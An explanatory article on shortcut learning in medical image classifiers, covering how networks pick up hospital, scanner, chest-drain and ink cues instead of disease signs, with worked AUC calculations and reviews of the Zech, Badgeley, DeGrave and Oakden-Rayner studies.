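# Shortcuts in medical image classifiers and the case for interpretable models

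## How an image classifier is trained and why it can learn the wrong cue

A medical image classifier is a program that scores how likely an image, such as a chest X-ray or a retinal scan, is to show a given disease. Most current classifiers are neural networks, which are functions with millions of adjustable numbers. A computer sets these numbers by working through a large collection of images already labeled with a diagnosis. Developers supply the images but don't describe what a disease such as pneumonia looks like, and the training procedure finds some rule that sorts them.

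That rule may have little to do with the disease. If most of the pneumonia cases in the collection came from one hospital, a network can score well by recognising that hospital's images. Such a rule is a *shortcut*. It relies on a cue that predicts the label in the training data but is not the sign of disease the model is meant to detect. Banerjee, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2023), in *“Shortcuts” Causing Bias in Radiology Artificial Intelligence*, give chest tubes and the markers on portable X-rays from intensive care as examples of these cues. A shortcut often arises from a *confounder*, a factor tied both to how an image looks and to how likely disease is in the data. The hospital is the standard example, since hospitals differ in their scanners and in how sick their patients are.

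Shortcuts are hard to notice because most networks are *black boxes*, models that are too complicated for a person to follow or that their owners keep secret. One response is a *post hoc explanation*, an account of a black box's output that a separate method produces after training. Another is to build an *interpretable model*, whose designers constrain its form so that a person can follow how it reaches its output. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that high-stakes decisions call for interpretable models. Her critics would rather audit black boxes, train them better or test them in clinical trials. The choice among these approaches depends a good deal on how shortcuts arise.

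### Lowering the loss

An X-ray enters a network as a grid of numbers, one for the brightness of each pixel. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds up the products, applies a simple nonlinear function and passes the results on. The last layer gives a single score *s*, which a standard formula turns into a probability of disease, *p* = 1/(1 + e^(−*s*)).

Training compares *p* with the label, usually using the cross-entropy loss, which equals −ln *p* for a diseased image and −ln(1 − *p*) for a healthy one. For a diseased image, the loss is 0.11 if *p* = 0.9 and 2.30 if *p* = 0.1, so confident errors produce a large loss. The computer averages the loss over a small batch of images, calculates whether slightly increasing each weight would raise or lower that average, and moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. This procedure, called stochastic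 gradient descent (SGD), repeats batch after batch for thousands of steps until the loss stops falling.

The formula contains only the probability and the label, with no term for lungs, fluid or tumours. Learning any pattern of pixels that correlates with the label will therefore lower the loss, whether it is the white haze of an infection or a letter that a technician placed in the corner of the film.

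### Internal tests, external tests and AUC

Developers hold back some images from training to test whether the network's rule works on images it has not seen. An *internal test* uses held-back images from the same hospitals as the training data, while an *external test* uses images from other hospitals. Internal tests take much less work because they need only one collection of images, split at random. They can detect a network that has merely memorised its training images, but not one that relies on a cue as common in the held-back images as in the training images.

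The usual measure of performance is the *AUC*, the chance that a randomly chosen diseased image scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one, with ties counting half. Suppose two diseased images score 0.9 and 0.4, and two healthy ones score 0.6 and 0.2. Three of the four possible pairs are in the right order, so the AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUC stands for "area under the curve". The curve plots the share of diseased images that the model flags against the share of healthy images that it wrongly flags, as the threshold for flagging varies. AUC is useful for comparing models because it doesn't require choosing a threshold, but it therefore doesn't show whether the threshold a clinic uses is a good one.

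### Clever Hans, stars and moons

In the early twentieth century, a German horse called Clever Hans appeared to do arithmetic in public. In 1907, the psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed that Hans was responding to involuntary movements by his trainer, who did not know he was giving the answers away. Hans answered correctly without being able to do arithmetic, and more shows with the trainer in view would only have made him seem more capable.

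In machine learning, a model that relies on the wrong cue is called a Clever Hans. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) describes two well-known image classifiers, one that recognised horses by a copyright tag in the corner of the photograph and one that recognised wolves by the snow behind them.

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) described many failures of this sort as shortcut learning and sorted decision rules by the tests they pass. Some rules work only on the training images. Shortcuts also work on new images from the same source, but fail when the source changes. A smaller group of rules, including the one the developers intended, keeps working when the images change in a systematic way.

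Geirhos and colleagues give a toy example in which a small network had to tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules fit these images perfectly, based on shape, location, or the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. The network learned location. It did well on new images with the same layout but did no better than chance once stars and moons could appear anywhere. Nothing in the training images favours shape over location, although a person would have used shape. The network's design also matters. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the whole image, could not have taken this shortcut.

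They put the pneumonia detector that Zech and colleagues tested in 2018 in the same class. It could identify the hospital an X-ray came from and improve its predictions by using that hospital's *prevalence*, the share of its images that show the disease.

### Two signals in one image

A small calculation shows how far internal and external results can differ. Suppose half the training images show the disease. A cue, such as a metal token, appears in 90% of diseased images and 10% of healthy ones. The real sign of disease appears in 75% of diseased images and 25% of healthy ones. Within each group, the two signals occur independently.

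The rule with the lowest possible loss then adds the log-odds from the cue and the sign, and predicts disease if the total is positive. The cue contributes ln(0.90/0.10) = 2.20 when present and −2.20 when absent; the sign contributes ln(0.75/0.25) = 1.10 or −1.10. If the cue is present and the sign absent, the total is 2.20 − 1.10 = 1.10, and the rule predicts disease. If the sign is present and the cue absent, the total is −1.10, and the rule predicts health. The rule therefore gives the same yes-or-no answers as one that uses only the cue.

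| Test | Rule using both signals | Real sign alone |
|---|---|---|
| Internal | accuracy 90%, AUC 0.945 | accuracy 75%, AUC 0.75 |
| External, cue in half of all images and unrelated to disease | accuracy 50%, AUC 0.625 | accuracy 75%, AUC 0.75 |
| External, cue in no image | accuracy 50%, AUC 0.75 | accuracy 75%, AUC 0.75 |

On the internal test, the rule is 15 percentage points more accurate than using the sign alone. At a hospital where the token is unrelated to disease, it is only as accurate as a coin toss. The last row shows that the AUC can be misleading. When no image has the token, the rule classifies every patient as healthy, but its scores still rank patients by the sign, so its AUC is as high as that of the sign alone.

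Learning the real sign also reduces the loss much less once the network has learned the cue. A model that answers 50% for every image has an average loss of 0.69. Learning the sign alone would reduce it to 0.56, and learning the cue alone would reduce it to 0.33. Adding the sign after the cue would reduce it only from 0.33 to 0.28. The sign then lowers the loss by 0.05 instead of 0.13, so training pushes the weights toward it less strongly.

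The optimisation worked correctly and found the best rule that the two signals allow for the training hospital. The model is also interpretable, because anyone who reads its two weights can see that a metal token counts for twice as much as the disease. In a neural network, the same rule would be spread over millions of weights.

Results on real X-rays are broadly similar, though less stark. In *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, Müller and Berens (2026) trained a network to detect pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) on images from the public CheXpert collection. They chose the training images so that in 95% of them effusion went with one sex and its absence with the other. The network reached an AUC of 0.79 both on the collection's standard test set and on a set with no link between sex and effusion. On a set that reversed the link, the AUC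 was 0.46, slightly worse than guessing.

The token rule would do far worse if its own cue were reversed, with an AUC of 0.145, so the real network had presumably learned something about effusion as well. The same kind of network learned more when Müller and Berens resampled the training images to weaken the link, reaching 0.88 on the standard set and 0.84 on the reversed one. A 95% link is severe, and they imposed it by hand. Still, a result of 0.79 on the standard test would have given a developer no particular reason to suspect that sex was involved.

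### Why simple patterns come first

In the token example, the network learns the cue because it is the better predictor. Networks can also learn a less predictive cue if it is simpler. The best-known evidence comes from *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020).

Shah and colleagues built images by stacking a handwritten digit from the MNIST collection on top of a small photograph from CIFAR-10. Every 0 sat above a car and every 1 above a truck, so either half was enough to tell the classes apart. They trained four standard network designs on these images, then shuffled one half at a time across the test images. Shuffling the digits reduced the networks' accuracy to chance, while shuffling the photographs had no effect. Yet one of the designs, when trained on the photographs alone, could tell cars from trucks 95.4% of the time. Another of the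 four, DenseNet121, is commonly used for medical images.

A further experiment used columns of numbers, which allowed an exact definition of simplicity as the fewest straight pieces a boundary needs to separate the classes. In one column, a single cut separated the classes with 95% accuracy. In each of the others, the classes alternated in seven bands, so separating them perfectly took six pieces. The networks used only the simple column and scored about 95% on new data. With that column removed, the same networks learned the banded columns and scored 100%. Relying on the simple cue therefore lowered their accuracy by about five points even on an internal test, a harm that the token example did not show. Averaging several networks did not fix the problem, and neither did adversarial training, which trains a network on deliberately perturbed inputs.

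It is unclear how far this result carries over to radiology, because the data were artificial. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) explains that researchers build datasets with obvious features because "feature" has no general and rigorous definition. The result also does not hold for all networks. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that some networks do use the photograph half of the same stacked images, so standard training misses a solution that the networks can represent.

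The order in which networks learn partly explains this. *Position* (2026), a paper that calls for more study of training as it unfolds, summarises evidence that networks trained with SGD first learn differences between the average images of the classes, then how pairs of pixels vary together, and only later more complicated statistics. A token that always sits in the same corner shows up in the average image, while a small tumour that may lie anywhere in the lung mostly does not. *Position* cautions that networks may really prefer patterns that occur often, which tend to be simple ones, and *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) points out that "simple" has no single agreed meaning. I don't expect either caveat to help the radiologist much, since a mark on nearly every diseased film is both frequent and simple.

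*Beyond Distribution Shift* (2023) looked for the same tendency in networks trained on chest X-rays by recording how many layers it took for a network's prediction to settle. Predictions settled early when the healthy and diseased images came from different sources, which is consistent with the networks using a simple cue. The pattern was weaker for chest drains, a cue that occurs naturally in images of collapsed lungs, so some medical shortcuts are evidently less simple than others.

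In *To Use or not to Use Muon*, Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026) trained networks on handwritten digits to which they had added one bright pixel, whose position indicated the digit. They compare this pixel to the imprint a scanner leaves on a medical scan. The network trained with SGD relied more on the digit than on the pixel, while the one trained with Muon, a newer and faster method for updating the weights, relied more on the pixel. When they made the pixel brighter, Muon had the advantage over SGD instead. They think this happens because SGD learns features one after another, strongest first, while Muon learns them all at the same time. If they are right, a faint mark on a scan may do little harm under SGD and an obvious one a great deal, so "simplest first" is only a rough guide to what a network learns.

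Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, ask how the choice of cue depends on the amount of data. They treat learning as compression. A rule has a fixed cost *L*, the bits it takes to describe the rule, and a running cost *D*, the extra bits per image that its imperfect predictions leave over. With *N* training images the total is *L* + *N* × *D*, and the theory predicts that the network will learn whichever rule has the lowest total. A simple cue has a low *L*, so it wins when data are scarce. If the real sign predicts better, it takes over once *N* exceeds

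(*L* of the sign − *L* of the cue) / (*D* of the cue − *D* of the sign).

Marty and colleagues tested this on digits with added colours and watermarks. The dataset sizes at which their networks switched from one feature to another correlated closely with the predicted sizes (0.976). However, the images were artificial, and their features separate far more cleanly than those of an X-ray.

The metal token predicts the label better than the sign does, so the formula's denominator is negative and the network never comes to rely on the sign, however many images the same hospital supplies. More data can even push a network towards the wrong cue. In another of their experiments, the watermarks predicted the label better than the digit did, but a network had to memorise many patterns to use them. The networks relied on the digit when they had moderate amounts of data and moved to the watermarks when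 they had more. Similarly, a network trained on a large hospital archive could plausibly learn a complex scanner signature that it would not learn from a smaller archive. On this theory, training on images from more varied sources helps, because a cue that holds at one hospital and fails at the next becomes a weaker predictor.

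## Hospitals, scanners and data sources as predictors of disease

If a disease is far more common at one hospital than at another, a classifier trained on images from both can use the hospital as a cue for the disease. More varied training images therefore don't always weaken a shortcut. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) demonstrated this with pneumonia detectors.

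### Three hospital systems and one pooled network

Zech and colleagues collected 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. Of these, 112,120 came from the Clinical Center of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), 42,396 from Mount Sinai in New York and 3,807 from the Indiana University network. The prevalence of pneumonia was 34.2% at Mount Sinai, 1.2% at NIH and 1.0% in Indiana.

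Some of this difference is real. Most of the Mount Sinai X-rays came from portable scanners, which hospitals use for inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department, while all the Indiana patients were outpatients. The rest probably comes from the labels. At Mount Sinai, software labeled the images from radiologists' reports, and it counted an image as positive even if the report mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility. The labels from the other two systems followed a stricter standard.

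The networks copied the design of CheXNet, an earlier pneumonia detector. Zech and colleagues trained one on NIH images, one on Mount Sinai images and one on both, and kept all the Indiana images for external tests. They measured these AUCs:

| Training images | Tested at NIH | Tested at Mount Sinai | Tested on both together | Tested in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
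| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The pooled network scored 0.931 overall, but within each hospital it distinguished patients with pneumonia from those without it only about as well as the network trained on that hospital alone. The pooled network scored 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH, compared with 0.802 and 0.750 for the single-hospital networks.

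The pooled network's AUC in Indiana was 0.815, well below its 0.931 on the internal test but higher than either single-hospital network achieved there. Indiana had only 39 images with pneumonia, so this comparison is imprecise (the 95% confidence interval for 0.815 runs from 0.745 to 0.885). Still, there is no sign that pooling made the network worse for Indiana's patients, though it did make the internal test a poor guide to how the network would perform there.

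A clinic that relied on the internal test could underestimate how many false alarms to expect. Zech and colleagues set the threshold separately for each test so that the network caught at least 95% of pneumonia cases, as a screening tool might. The network trained on pooled data then wrongly flagged 29% of the images without pneumonia in the internal test and 77% of those in the Indiana test.

### Why sorting by hospital scores about 0.86

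A program could score well on the pooled test without looking at the lungs, by flagging every image from Mount Sinai and none from NIH. The test contained 8,388 images from Mount Sinai and 22,062 from NIH. At each site's overall prevalence, about 2,869 of the Mount Sinai images and 265 of the NIH images would show pneumonia. The program would catch the first group and miss the second. It would also wrongly flag about 5,519 healthy images from Mount Sinai and correctly clear about 21,797 from NIH.

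- Its *sensitivity*, the share of diseased images that it flags, is 2,869 / (2,869 + 265) = 0.915.
- Its *specificity*, the share of healthy images that it leaves unflagged, is 21,797 / (21,797 + 5,519) = 0.798.

When a program gives only two different scores, its AUC is the average of its sensitivity and specificity, here 0.857. Zech and colleagues ran this check on the actual test images and got 0.861. Their accuracy figures imply that nearly 36% of the Mount Sinai test images showed pneumonia, slightly more than in the whole collection. This explains most of the difference.

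The AUC is the share of image pairs that a classifier orders correctly, so it can be split by where the two images in each pair came from. The shares below use the same estimated counts.

| Diseased image from | Healthy image from | Share of all pairs | AUC from sorting by hospital | AUC of the pooled network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mount Sinai | NIH | 73.0% | 1 | at least 0.98 (inferred) |
| Mount Sinai | Mount Sinai | 18.5% | 0.5 | 0.805 |
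| NIH | NIH | 6.7% | 0.5 | 0.733 |
| NIH | Mount Sinai | 1.7% | 0 | not reported |

In almost three-quarters of the pairs, the diseased image came from Mount Sinai and the healthy one from NIH. Given its modest results within each hospital, the pooled network must have ordered about 98% or more of those pairs correctly to reach an overall AUC of 0.931. Severe pneumonia is easier to see, so severe cases at Mount Sinai might explain some of that success, but they are unlikely to explain the whole jump from about 0.8 to 0.98.

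A pooled test can hide missed cases from one source. NIH supplies only about 8% of the pneumonia cases in the test, so a network could miss more than half of them and still catch 95% of the total.

### Changing the prevalence on purpose

These results suggest that the network used the hospital as a cue, but the hospitals also differ in many other ways. Zech and colleagues therefore built five training collections that differed only in how they divided the pneumonia cases between the hospitals. Each had 10,000 patients from Mount Sinai and 10,000 from NIH, with an overall prevalence of 5%. The last column below shows the results of a calculation like the one above, for a test set with the same prevalences.

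| Prevalence at Mount Sinai | Prevalence at NIH | Internal AUC | AUC in Indiana | Sorting by hospital alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 | 0.76 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 | 0.71 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 | 0.50 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 | 0.71 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 | 0.76 |

When pneumonia was equally common in the images from both hospitals, the network did as well in Indiana as on the internal test. The internal score rose as the difference in prevalence grew, whichever hospital had more pneumonia. Because the number of images and the overall prevalence stayed the same, this is good evidence that the networks used the hospital an image came from to predict pneumonia.

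The evidence that they also became worse in Indiana is weaker. The external AUC fell from 0.732 to 0.641 in the most skewed collection, but both figures come from the same few dozen cases and their confidence intervals overlap. Zech and colleagues tested whether each network's internal score exceeded its external one, but did not test whether the external scores differed from one another. Still, a fall would be expected if a network had learned to recognize the hospital instead of some of the signs of pneumonia.

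### How a network recognises a hospital

Zech and colleagues also trained a separate network to identify the hospital system an X-ray came from. It was correct for 99.95% of the test images from NIH, 99.98% from Mount Sinai and 95.6% from Indiana.

They then drew activation maps, which divide the image into a 7 × 7 grid and show how strongly the evidence at each position indicates a given hospital. For 100 NIH images, an average of 35.7 of the 49 positions were each enough to identify NIH with at least 95% certainty. The corners were especially informative. Technicians place a metal token there to mark the patient's left or right side, and the tokens differ between hospitals.

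These maps came from the network trained to identify the hospital, not from the pneumonia network. They show that information about the hospital was available almost everywhere in the image. The evidence that a pneumonia network would use that information comes from the experiment with altered prevalences. The count of 35.7 may overstate how widely the cue is spread, because each position in the network's last layer depends on pixels well outside its own square.

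Training at a single hospital doesn't remove the problem. Another network distinguished Mount Sinai's portable X-rays taken on inpatient wards from those taken in the emergency department without error in 6,254 test images. Pneumonia was more common on the wards, at 41.1% against 32.8%. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the hospital's archive stored the emergency images with inverted colours, so that air looked white, and with distinctive text. Zech and colleagues noticed this only when they looked through the images by hand. The difference is obvious side by side, but developers who work with tens of thousands of images may never make that comparison.

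Scanners can leave marks that are much harder to see. Bender, Knopp and colleagues (2026), in *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models*, studied photoacoustic imaging, a newer technique in which short laser pulses make tissue give off ultrasound. Each of the four devices they examined, all the same commercial model, had its own "fingerprint" of differences in laser energy, sensor noise and faulty sensors. In one device, every eighth sensor responded slightly too early, which produced streaks in the image.

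Two of the devices had supplied images of 295 people, 153 of whom had peripheral artery disease, a narrowing of the arteries in the legs. Bender and colleagues tried to remove the devices' fingerprints in five steps, including filling in the signals of broken sensors and aligning the skin at the same depth. The images from the two devices then looked much more alike, but a network could still identify the device perfectly (AUC 1.0).

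They also cut the images into small patches and trained networks on those. This avoids the uncertainty in the activation maps, because a network can't use pixels it never receives. A patch of 3 × 3 millimetres, about 1% of the image, still gave an AUC of 0.98 with all the wavelengths of light and 0.74 with only one. Cropping out a visible marker would therefore not have hidden the device.

A fingerprint does harm only if it helps to predict the label, so Bender and colleagues varied how closely the device and the disease went together. Each training set had 48 images of healthy people and 48 of patients, and each device supplied half of the total. They measured the link with the phi coefficient, which for these numbers is

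φ = (patients on device 1 − patients on device 2) / 48.

The link between device and disease, φ, is 0 if each device supplies 24 patients and −0.5 if device 1 supplies 12 and device 2 supplies 36. A network trained at −0.5 did well only on test images with a similar or stronger link in the same direction. Its AUC fell steadily as the link weakened and then reversed, and its specificity differed by 0.50 between the two devices. A network trained at 0 kept a stable AUC throughout. The bias was already apparent at a φ of 0.25 in either direction, a split of 30 patients to 18 that could occur by chance in a small study.

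Bender and colleagues attribute part of the effect to the device being easier to recognise than the disease, which their networks detected with an AUC of only about 0.77. An equally strong link between device and disease may do less harm where the disease is easier to see. The experiment's main claim is less certain because the two devices with patient images were different versions of the same model, so some of the differences between them may come from the version, not the individual machine. The test set was also small, at 64 people.

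### Hip fractures, with scanners and patients matched

Bender and colleagues could set the link between device and disease by choosing their training images. A researcher can instead choose the test images for a network that is already trained. Several members of Zech's team did this with hip X-rays from Mount Sinai in *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables* (Badgeley, Zech and colleagues, 2019).

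One study used 23,557 X-rays from 12 scanners, about 3% of which showed a fracture. Its models predicted fracture from the image alone with an AUC of 0.78. They also predicted 19 other things better than chance, including the scanner model (1.00), its manufacturer (0.98) and whether the doctor had marked the order as a priority (0.79). A model that used only such facts about the hospital's procedures, without the X-ray, predicted fracture with an AUC of 0.89. Adding the image did not improve its predictions.

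To find out what the image model had learned, Badgeley and colleagues varied which healthy images they tested it on. They kept all 207 fracture images and chose roughly one healthy image for each, making the healthy group more like the fracture group with each successive test.

| How they chose the healthy images | AUC of the image model |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.77 |
| Similar age and sex | 0.76 |
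| Also similar body mass index, pain and recent falls | 0.67 |
| Also similar scanner, department and other hospital variables | 0.52 |

In the last test the model did no better than guessing (confidence interval 0.46 to 0.58). It had learned little or nothing about fractures from hip X-rays beyond what these variables already conveyed. Matching on age and sex alone, the more usual precaution, would have revealed almost none of this.

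The model had little chance of learning to detect fractures. Badgeley and colleagues shrank each X-ray to 299 × 299 pixels and passed it through a network trained on everyday photographs. They then reduced the result to ten numbers and fitted a simple formula to those. A thin fracture line could easily have been lost in these steps, and the scanner was the best predictor of eight of the ten numbers. The team chose this method because they needed to train many models quickly, and the training data contained only 572 images with fractures. The experiment shows that a model can reach an AUC of 0.78 without detecting fractures, but not that a better model would do the same.

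A better hip fracture detector, built by Gale and colleagues in Adelaide, kept an AUC of 0.99 when Badgeley and colleagues repeated their test on images matched for possible confounders. It first located the hip joint, then cropped the image around it and examined it at 1,024 × 1,024 pixels. It had twice as many training images as the detector they had tested earlier, more of them with fractures, and more carefully checked labels. All its patients came from emergency departments, so their care probably varied less. Badgeley and colleagues had fewer variables to match on in the Adelaide data, which makes the result somewhat less conclusive, but the AUC of 0.99 makes it unlikely that the detector relied much on the variables they did match.

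Whether a model should use such variables depends partly on who uses its output. Badgeley and colleagues accept that a system working on its own may benefit from them, since patients from some departments are more likely to have a fracture. But a doctor who combines the model's score with what she already knows may count the same evidence twice. For example, the score may be high partly because the patient is old, and the doctor may then raise her estimate again because of the patient's age.

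A simulation of a doctor combining the score with the patient's details used a formula that treats the two as independent. The combination reached an AUC of 0.84, compared with 0.86 for a model that accounted for the overlap between them. Patient details alone gave 0.79, so the doctor in this simulation would still have gained from the score, but less than she might have.

### COVID-19 datasets assembled from separate sources

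At Mount Sinai the scanner only made a fracture more or less likely, but in many of the datasets that researchers assembled early in the COVID-19 pandemic, the source of an image completely determined its label. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) reproduced a typical one in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. Its 408 positive images came from an online collection of figures in scientific publications and other web sources. Its negative images were the 112,120 NIH X-rays that Zech's team had used, all from before the pandemic. Any consistent difference between the two sources, such as the lettering on the film or how figures were cropped, therefore perfectly predicted the COVID-19 label.

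For comparison, they assembled a second dataset from more similar sources. Its positive and negative images all came from hospitals around Valencia, Spain, although the negatives came from a single hospital and an earlier period. They trained networks on each dataset and tested them on both.

DeGrave and colleagues report internal AUCs above 0.99 for both datasets and external AUCs of 0.76 and 0.70. The networks thus lost about half or somewhat more of their advantage over guessing. Drawing all the images from one region did not prevent the drop.

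DeGrave and colleagues considered several other explanations for the gap. They found the same gap with a smaller network and a simple regression model, which suggests it did not arise because large networks are especially prone to learning the wrong cue. The gap also persisted when they counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19. They checked this because the two datasets might have defined the disease differently. Doctors tend to publish X-rays that show COVID-19 clearly, while the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, which can be positive when the lungs look normal.

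They then looked for the cues using three methods, starting with heat maps, which colour the parts of an image that most affected the network's output. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted the left and right markers, arrows added for publication, the edges of the image, and the outlines of the heart and diaphragm, where radiologists don't normally look for COVID-19.

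A heat map shows where a cue is but not which of its features matter. To investigate those features, DeGrave and colleagues trained a pair of generative networks, which produce new images. One altered negative X-rays until they resembled positive ones, and the other did the reverse. To discourage unnecessary changes, training also required that altering an image and then altering it back restore the original. The generated images had cloudier or clearer lungs, as one would hope, but also different markers and brightness at the borders. The networks could learn any difference between the two groups of images, so their changes might not have matched what the COVID-19 classifiers used. But when DeGrave and colleagues tested the classifiers on the altered images, the predictions reliably changed.

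Finally, they edited images by hand to test single cues directly. When they swapped the markers between a positive and a negative X-ray, the output for the negative image rose from log-odds of −13.86 to −0.01, or from a probability of about one in a million to almost one half. The output for the positive image fell from 10.00 to 4.37, which is still a probability of about 99%. Swapping 1,000 random patches of the same size had significantly less effect. In another image, moving the shoulders into the top corners, where they usually appeared in the positive images, raised the log-odds by about 6.5 but left the probability below 1%. The markers and the shoulders clearly mattered, but no single edit reversed a diagnosis, so the networks evidently combined them with other cues.

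DeGrave and colleagues trained these networks themselves, following published methods. *The pitfalls of using open data to develop deep learning solutions* (2021) reports similar failures in three published COVID-19 detectors. All three had AUCs above 0.93 on COVIDx, a widely used public dataset, but performed much worse on outside images and could not distinguish the patient groups in realistic hospital data. A later audit, *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, found that image sharpness and contrast alone predicted the label in COVIDx, though not in three datasets that medical professionals had curated.

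These models likely harmed few patients. DeGrave told the University of Washington's Allen School that their clinical use was probably "rare or nonexistent", since hospitals diagnosed COVID-19 with laboratory tests. In Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, he and Janizek recommend that every institution in a study supply both positive and negative images. This rule would have excluded the worst datasets, but Zech's hospitals all supplied both, and the difference in prevalence between hospitals was still enough to create a shortcut.

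Better-collected data can make performance much more consistent across data sources. *A Generalizable Artificial Intelligence Model for COVID-19 Classification Task Using Chest X-ray* (2022) describes a detector with an AUC of 0.82 on later images from its own source and between 0.79 and 0.82 on three outside datasets, even though the scanners came from a different mix of manufacturers. Its internal score was lower than the 0.99 of the earlier networks but predicted performance elsewhere far better. However, with one fixed threshold, the model caught only about half of the COVID-19 cases at each site.

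A model can score as well at a new hospital as at the original one without having learned the disease. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex, and whether the X-ray beam had entered from the front or the back, about as well at new hospitals as at the original ones. Patient positioning also differed between positive and negative images in a similar way in both of their datasets. If men were more likely to have COVID-19 at both the old and the new hospital, a network could use sex as a cue and do well on the external test. Shortcuts may therefore have contributed even to the scores of 0.70 and 0.76 that remained after the drop.

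## Treatment marks, patient traits and correlated findings as cues

Testing a network at other hospitals may not expose a shortcut if the cue is linked to the disease in much the same way everywhere. Patients' sex may have been such a cue in the COVID-19 networks. Marks of treatment can be too, since doctors around the world treat a collapsed lung with the same kind of tube. A network that relies on such cues may do well in tests at every hospital and still be useless in clinical practice.

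### Chest drains in images of collapsed lungs

A pneumothorax is air that has leaked into the space around a lung, causing the lung to partly or fully collapse. The usual treatment is a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out and is easy to see on an X-ray. Patients often have another X-ray once the drain is in place. If the radiologist's report still mentions the pneumothorax, the image enters the dataset as a positive case.

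In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) examined a network that Zech had trained on the NIH X-rays, following the CheXNet design. A radiologist reviewing its errors noticed that many of the pneumothoraces it had missed had no chest drain. He then found a drain in 80% of the pneumothorax cases in the test images. The network's AUC was 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one.

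The overall AUC of 0.87 is slightly odd, because it should be 0.8 × 0.94 + 0.2 × 0.77 = 0.91 if all three figures were calculated with the same healthy images. The comparison groups presumably differed, but the gap between 0.94 and 0.77 is still wide. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also report that 90% of the network's positive calls were correct when there was a drain, compared with 60% when there was none. This is weaker evidence, because the share of correct calls also depends on how common the disease is in each group.

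A hospital using this network to warn doctors about collapsed lungs (pneumothorax) would want it to find untreated cases, because these can kill, while treated ones are usually harmless. But the network is worst at finding untreated cases. Its overall AUC comes mostly from patients whose doctors had already made the diagnosis.

The difference in AUC doesn't prove that the network used the drains, because doctors may be more likely to drain a large pneumothorax, which is also easier to see. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) helps to rule out this explanation. In both datasets it covers, networks gave higher pneumothorax scores to images with a drain, for men and for women, and even when the image showed no pneumothorax. The size of the pneumothorax can't explain the higher scores in those images, although some of these patients may have had other traces of a recent one.

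Drains also act as a cue outside the NIH hospital. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) reports that performance fell on both NIH images and CheXpert, which comes from a different hospital, when the test left out images with drains. An external test that included the usual mix of treated patients would therefore have given false reassurance.

Whether the drain is a bad cue depends on the task. A researcher counting past pneumothoraces in an archive could reasonably use drains to find them, since her count can include patients who have already been treated.

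### Surgical ink around moles

Dermatologists often mark a suspicious mole with violet ink before they remove it. Unlike a drain, the ink appears before anyone has confirmed the diagnosis, so it indicates the doctor's suspicion. If a network raises its score because of the ink, the increase reflects that suspicion rather than an independent second opinion.

Winkler, Fink and colleagues (2019), in *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*, tested how ink affected a melanoma classifier already approved as a medical device in Europe. They used three sets of images, each showing 130 lesions. According to M3 India's *Association between surgical skin markings in dermoscopic images and diagnostic performance* (2019), 107 of the lesions were benign moles and 23 were melanomas.

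The ink raised the network's melanoma scores and significantly lowered its specificity, so more benign moles were misclassified as melanoma (Healio, 2019). In a group of this size, each drop of ten percentage points in specificity adds about 11 of these false alarms. Heat maps also linked the false alarms to the blue markings.

The experiment shows that ink changes the network's output, but not why. The most likely explanation is that melanomas in the training images had ink around them more often than benign moles did. But some melanomas contain blue areas, so the network may instead have responded to the ink's colour. Either way, clinics that use the device should photograph a mole before marking it.

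### Testing within subgroups

A label such as "pneumothorax" covers several groups of cases, and an average over all of them can hide poor results on one group. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues call this general problem *hidden stratification*, and they tried three ways to find such groups.

The first method is to list the important kinds of case in advance and label the test images accordingly. Researchers did this for the hip fracture detector from Adelaide, which had kept its AUC of 0.99 in Badgeley's matched test. It caught 98.1% of all fractures but only 90.0% of subtle ones and 91.1% of those in the neck of the thigh bone. The difficulty of seeing subtle fractures and the relative rarity of neck fractures are enough to explain these weaker results. A weak result in a subgroup is therefore a reason to look for a shortcut, but not proof of one.

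Listing the groups in advance works only for groups that someone has thought of. An expert found the drains by the second method, which is to look through the network's errors for a pattern. This takes less labeling, but the expert has to recognise the pattern and may well miss a group that appears only a few times in the test set.

The third method automates the search. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues grouped images for which the network computed similar numbers just before its final score. For pneumothorax, drains appeared in 17% of images in one group with many errors and in 84% of images in a group with few. An expert comparing the two groups would probably have noticed the drains. On a collection of bone and joint X-rays, however, the method barely separated the kinds of case the network classified well from those it classified badly.

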